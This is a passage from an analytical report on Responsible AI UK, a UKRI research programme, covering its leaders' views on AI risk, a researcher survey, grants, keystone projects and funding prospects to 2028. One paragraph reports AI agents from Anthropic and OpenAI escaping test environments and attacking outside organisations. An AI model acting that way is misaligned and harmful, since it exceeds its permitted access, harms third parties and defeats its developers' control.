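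Ramchurn did not answer that argument in his remarks. Misuse of personal data is a good reason to study the AI we already have, but it has no bearing on whether a future system could escape control. He also went further than his colleagues by giving a flat assurance. Hall had accepted that the extreme risks might include a threat to humanity's existence, and Khareghani welcomed RAi UK on launch day as a chance to showcase British research on AI safety.

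Neff made a better case for the programme's priorities. She told the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in November 2023 that AI safety is not only a future challenge or a technical problem, because "employers and workers are facing challenges now" and need help from researchers, policymakers and civil society. One can accept this argument without denying the larger risk. Ramchurn had softened his own position by December, when the University of Southampton's *How are Responsible AI UK connecting the AI ecosystem* (2023) quoted him on the need to address harms from "current and future AI systems".

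Later events have made Ramchurn's original statement harder to defend. Kelly reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic admitted in 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from testing environments and breached other organisations. CEPA describes a similar case in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library for AI developers. Neither incident came close to threatening humanity, but in both, developers lost control of a capable system, which is the first step in the argument Ramchurn had dismissed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September over the risk of human extinction, and that heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

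#### The survey of AI researchers

On 11 December 2025, RAi UK published a blog post about a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. The survey was part of Public Voices in AI, a project that UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025) describes as part of UKRI's responsible AI programme. Two years earlier, Camrose had mentioned "expert surveys into AI risk" among RAi UK's plans.

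The team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam's post, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, reported that only about 3% gave existential risk as their greatest worry. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9% and misinformation with 8.8%. Karanam called the results "a clear corrective" to media hype about extinction.

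That conclusion is too strong. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe may still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The survey measured what comes first to researchers' minds, not how likely they thought extinction was. A survey by the research group AI Impacts did ask about likelihood, and half of its respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in that survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective.

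The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and human "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. With existential risk, these total about 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. Nearly 25% of answers, though, mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. So Karanam was right about the order of researchers' concerns, but the post understates how many of them worry about advanced AI.

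#### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

By September 2026 RAi UK's leaders were writing about testing the most advanced AI models. Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would now review such systems. On 11 September Responsible AI UK published a post by Aled Lloyd Owen, with contributions from Neff, Ramchurn and Hall, on what its title called "the end of the road for mutual collaboration" in assessing frontier AI.

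This was quite different from telling the public not to be afraid, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Ramchurn had changed his mind about extinction. Outside testing also matters for accountability and national security, and a responsible AI programme has good reason to object when a company avoids it.

The prediction in the title looks premature. In a written answer of 3 December, included in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told MPs that AISI still had a strong relationship with Anthropic and was continuing to test the world's most capable models before their release. Elmore did not say whether Anthropic had since handed over the model it withheld in September, so his answer shows that cooperation continued but not that AISI has access to everything it wants to test.

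## The first grants, the planned end date and the position in 2026

RAi UK invited its first grant applications on 7 July 2023, less than a month after the announcement. In April, before the award started, the TAS hub had already commissioned a series of projects that RAi UK says were designed to lead into its own work. In one, researchers built a robot that nodded and blinked while people talked to it, to find out whether these gestures made people trust it too much. In another, researchers tested whether members of the public would act on legal advice from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots.

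### Town halls and early calls

RAi UK held town halls in London on 26 June 2023, Belfast on 11 September, Glasgow on 25 September and Cardiff on 11 October. In London, it divided the audience into roundtables on standards and regulation, the future of work, health and social care, defence and justice, and sustainability. By its first annual report, it had working groups on health, on defence and justice, on law and governance, and on public dialogue, but none on sustainability or the future of work.

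RAi UK says that its four town halls and 22 roundtables "directly influenced our funding calls", but that can hardly be true of the first two calls. The Impact Accelerator, for teams that wanted to put existing research to use, opened on 7 July. International Partnerships, for work with research organisations abroad, opened on 31 July, when only the London meeting had taken place. The claim is more plausible for the large "keystone" projects, because their full call came out seven weeks after the Cardiff meeting.

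According to UKRI, RAi UK had delivered £13 million of research funding by May 2024. The keystone projects received £10.5 million of this, leaving about £2.5 million for the eighteen projects in the first two schemes, or roughly £140,000 each. One team, at Sheffield Hallam University, drew up twelve principles for holding police forces to account for their use of AI. Another, at the University of the Arts London, worked on music generators that can learn from small collections of recordings, because mainstream systems favour Western traditions.

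In its first year RAi UK received more than 370 applications across all its schemes and funded 23 projects, about one in sixteen. The projects involved researchers at 28 British universities and more than 150 partners outside academia.

### The keystone projects

RAi UK's *Keystone Projects* (2023), its guidance for applicants, offered up to £10 million for three to five consortia, each receiving £2 million to £3.5 million. Applicants had fifteen days from the full call on 30 November to register their interest, and the winners had to start by 1 May 2024. Each bid had to address at least one of three themes: responsible use of AI in organisations and economies, ways to limit harm while keeping the benefits, and AI law and regulation in an international context. In the call, published four weeks after the Bletchley summit, RAi UK said that the government had recently highlighted longer-term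 safety, while short- and medium-term risks "remain outstanding".

Because RAi UK was funding its own field, it needed rules against favouring its own investigators. They could not lead a keystone project or charge their time to one, but they could take part as co-investigators or advisers. Nobody could join more than one bid, and each university could lead only one bid at the full proposal stage.

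Every keystone project also had to reserve 20% of its money and its researchers' time for joint work with RAi UK, the other keystones, the AI hubs and the doctoral centres. The teams would decide on that work as they went along. Across £10.5 million of grants, the reserved money comes to £2.1 million. This requirement was probably the programme's best tool for connecting the field, because it paid people to work together after they had won their grants.

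The University of Southampton and UKRI announced the winners and two smaller "satellite" projects in May 2024 (University of Southampton, 2024). The five awards total £11.9 million, which UKRI rounded to £12 million.

| Project | Lead | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROBabLE Futures | Northumbria University | nearly £3.5 million | Helping police and courts to handle uncertain results from AI |
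| AdSoLve | Queen Mary University of London | about £3.5 million | Addressing the limitations of LLMs in medicine and law |
| PHAWM | University of Glasgow | about £3.5 million | Tools that let people without a background in AI audit AI systems |
| Public Voices in AI (satellite) | Digital Good Network, with the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute | £750,000 | Bringing public views into AI research and policy |
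| Economic Landscape Analysis (satellite) | The Productivity Institute | £650,000 | Finding out how responsible AI can raise productivity |

RAi UK funded three keystone projects, the fewest its guidance allowed, and gave each about the maximum, which took it £500,000 over its planned budget. Large grants suit difficult problems but reach fewer teams. Northumbria and Queen Mary were outside the eight founding universities, so most of this money went beyond the original consortium. The programme had aimed to fund at least one project on each theme, but none of the three appears to be mainly about international regulation.

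### The extra £4 million

The Technology Missions Fund provided another £4 million in 2024, bringing RAi UK's total to £35 million. UKRI said the money would support both the keystones and the satellites. The satellites cost £1.4 million. It is unclear what the other £2.6 million paid for, because UKRI also said the £10.5 million for the keystones came from money it had allocated when the programme began.

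UKRI's original call included an optional £5 million for the second year, and the satellites started on 1 April 2024, the first day of the 2024–25 financial year. The £4 million may therefore have been a smaller version of that option, although UKRI did not make the connection.

In its first annual report, RAi UK gives three different figures for the money it had "deployed": £14.6 million, over £15 million and over £17 million. The lowest is close to the £13 million plus the funding for the two satellites. The highest may include the skills projects and the research of RAi UK's own staff. All three must refer to commitments, since UKRI had planned to pay only £10 million in the first two financial years, before the extra £4 million.

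Under UKRI's suggested split, a £25 million award would have included about £16.7 million for projects. RAi UK had therefore promised most of its project money within about a year and a half, and its later calls were much smaller. It awarded £200,000 in collaboration grants, and in June 2026 it was offering its researchers another £200,000 in credits for Amazon's cloud computing service, in awards of £2,500 or £5,000 (RAi UK, 2026).

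RAi UK committed early to the keystone projects, which gave the teams nearly four years to work. As a result, most of its research until 2028 would follow questions it had chosen in 2023, although the field has changed a great deal since then. The 20% reserve leaves the keystone teams some room to adapt.

### When the award ends

Published accounts differ on how long the programme lasts. UKRI set a grant period of 1 May 2023 to 31 March 2028 in its call, which is 59 months, but described it as five years. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* also says five years, while UKRI says four years in the May 2024 notice.

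The planned end date is almost certainly 31 March 2028. RAi UK allowed keystone projects to last up to 47 months, and a 47-month project starting on 1 May 2024 would end that day. The summary at the top of UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects* gives 48 months, which would take the projects to 30 April 2028, a month after the programme's funding stops, but the same page later gives 47. The 48 is probably a rounded figure.

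"Five years" is correct counting by financial years, from 2023–24 to 2027–28. "Four years" fits the time that remained when UKRI announced the keystones. RAi UK set the 47-month limit seven months into the programme, which suggests that UKRI did not change the dates in the call when it made the award.

The keystone teams must finish on time because RAi UK ruled out "no-cost extensions". Research funders often grant these to give a team more time but no more money, for example when it has struggled to recruit. RAi UK also barred the teams from departing from their yearly spending plans by more than 5%, and they would lose any unspent money.

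Each keystone team must send RAi UK a final report within a month of finishing, so a team that uses its full 47 months may submit its report in April 2028, after the programme's funding has stopped. RAi UK may then have no staff to publicise the results of its largest projects or bring them to policymakers. Ending the keystone projects six months earlier would have avoided this.

### Reported results

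The University of Southampton said the programme would deliver "world-leading best practices" and a toolkit for all key sectors of the economy, and connect British research with leading centres abroad. The totals of contacts and publications in the 2025 annual report are weak evidence that it has done so.

RAi UK says in the report that private companies made up 57% of the organisations it engaged, British universities 19% and overseas institutions 7%. On those percentages, about 79 of the 108 universities were British, nearly three times as many as the 28 with researchers on the first 23 projects. The programme also reached more companies than one might expect of an academic network, though RAi UK does not say how many of the 236 did more than attend an event.

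The UK AI Research Symposium, held at Northumbria University in September 2025, is better evidence of connection. RAi UK organised it with two of UKRI's AI research hubs, which had no obligation to follow RAi UK. It drew 340 people from 59 institutions and, according to RAi UK, was the first event to bring together the AI researchers whom UKRI funds. This is close to what the founders promised, but it doesn't show whether the people who met there went on to work together.

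The projects have also produced the practical outputs that the bid described. A team at the University of Edinburgh wrote a handbook on teaching AI literacy, with a draft curriculum. It went by post to every secondary school in Scotland in August 2025, though that does not show that schools have used it. The PROBabLE Futures team prepared a checklist for police forces and gave evidence to government bodies and parliamentary committees.

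Coverage of "all key sectors" is less complete. RAi UK sorts its projects under seven headings. These include health, education, defence and transport, but not finance, energy or manufacturing. In 2024 it said that the keystones covered financial services, but by 2025 it had removed finance from its list of keystone sectors and added cultural heritage, media, the legal profession and education.

RAi UK said in its first annual report that it "has established" its international Ambassadors Council, but the council did not launch until October 2025, more than two years into the award. Its first meetings included members from China, Australia, the United States and India.

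RAi UK and the people it funds reported almost all of these results. An independent evaluation, of the kind UKRI commissions for programmes of this size, could check them, for example by asking Scottish teachers whether they use the handbook.

### RAi UK in 2026

Ramchurn was still chief executive when he signed the 2025 annual report. Neff, who directed the strategy group at the launch, had become deputy chief executive by the first annual report. By then Jones was chief operating officer and Calder had taken charge of skills. In July 2025 Bashar Nuseibeh, a specialist in software engineering, succeeded Joel Fischer as chair of research. Nuseibeh told RAi UK that the programme would do more on dependable AI engineering and on sustainability. In 2026 he and Neff hosted RAi UK's second research awards evening, where Kedar Pandya, an executive director of EPSRC, gave the opening remarks.

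The programme has also moved into supporting startups. It awarded three Enterprise Fellowships to academics starting companies: one for software that predicts dementia, one for a service that analyses "black box" recordings from autonomous systems, and one for cutting waste in banana processing. A larger scheme, Artificial Intelligence Responsibly, is intended to involve 300 researchers in startup competitions and end with seven funded companies. RAi UK listed five priorities for 2026: economic growth, AI in the NHS, "breaking down barriers to opportunity", security, and better ways to evaluate AI systems. The first three closely follow the "missions" the Labour government adopted in 2024.

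This makes sense for a programme that will need new funding, and it suits the commercial purpose of the Technology Missions Fund. But an organisation that launches AI companies and promotes AI in hospitals may find it harder to conclude that a particular system should not be used at all.

Funding from the Technology Missions Fund was due to end in March 2025, and RAi UK has since described its grants as EPSRC money. RAi UK's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) for collaboration grants named EPSRC as the funder and required projects to finish by 31 March 2026 unless the University of Southampton agreed another date. Under the terms, Southampton did not have to pay a grant holder if EPSRC had not sent it enough money.

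The programme showed no sign of winding down in mid-2026. RAi UK scheduled a "Strategy Update" webinar for 18 June, and its website listed a second research symposium for 24 November and a meeting of the whole programme for 20 January 2027.

### Prospects after March 2028

The programme's future after March 2028 is unsettled. The closing chapter of RAi UK's 2025 annual report deals with plans for 2026 and does not mention the end of the award. RAi UK has given two figures for the programme's follow-on funding. The higher, £3 million, would last only about seven months at the £5 million a year that UKRI had planned to spend, and much of it probably belongs to individual projects.

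UKRI is still funding research in this area. Under a new "AI Strategic Framework", it has opened a competition worth up to £10 million for work on explainable AI, the first competition in its IS8 AI Programme. It hopes to run more, "subject to budgets". The money could support some of the researchers RAi UK funds now, but the competition does not replace RAi UK's main job of connecting the field.

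Some of the work could continue without a central programme. The AI hubs could keep the symposium going, and anyone can use the free teaching materials from the skills projects. The staff who run the network and its grants are harder to replace.

The TAS programme is the nearest precedent. UKRI held an open competition for a programme with a wider subject rather than simply renewing TAS, and the TAS hub's leaders won. RAi UK's team would be well placed to win a similar competition. The last one took about five months from the opening of the call to the start of the award, so on the same timetable UKRI would need to open a new one by about November 2027 for a successor to start in April 2028.
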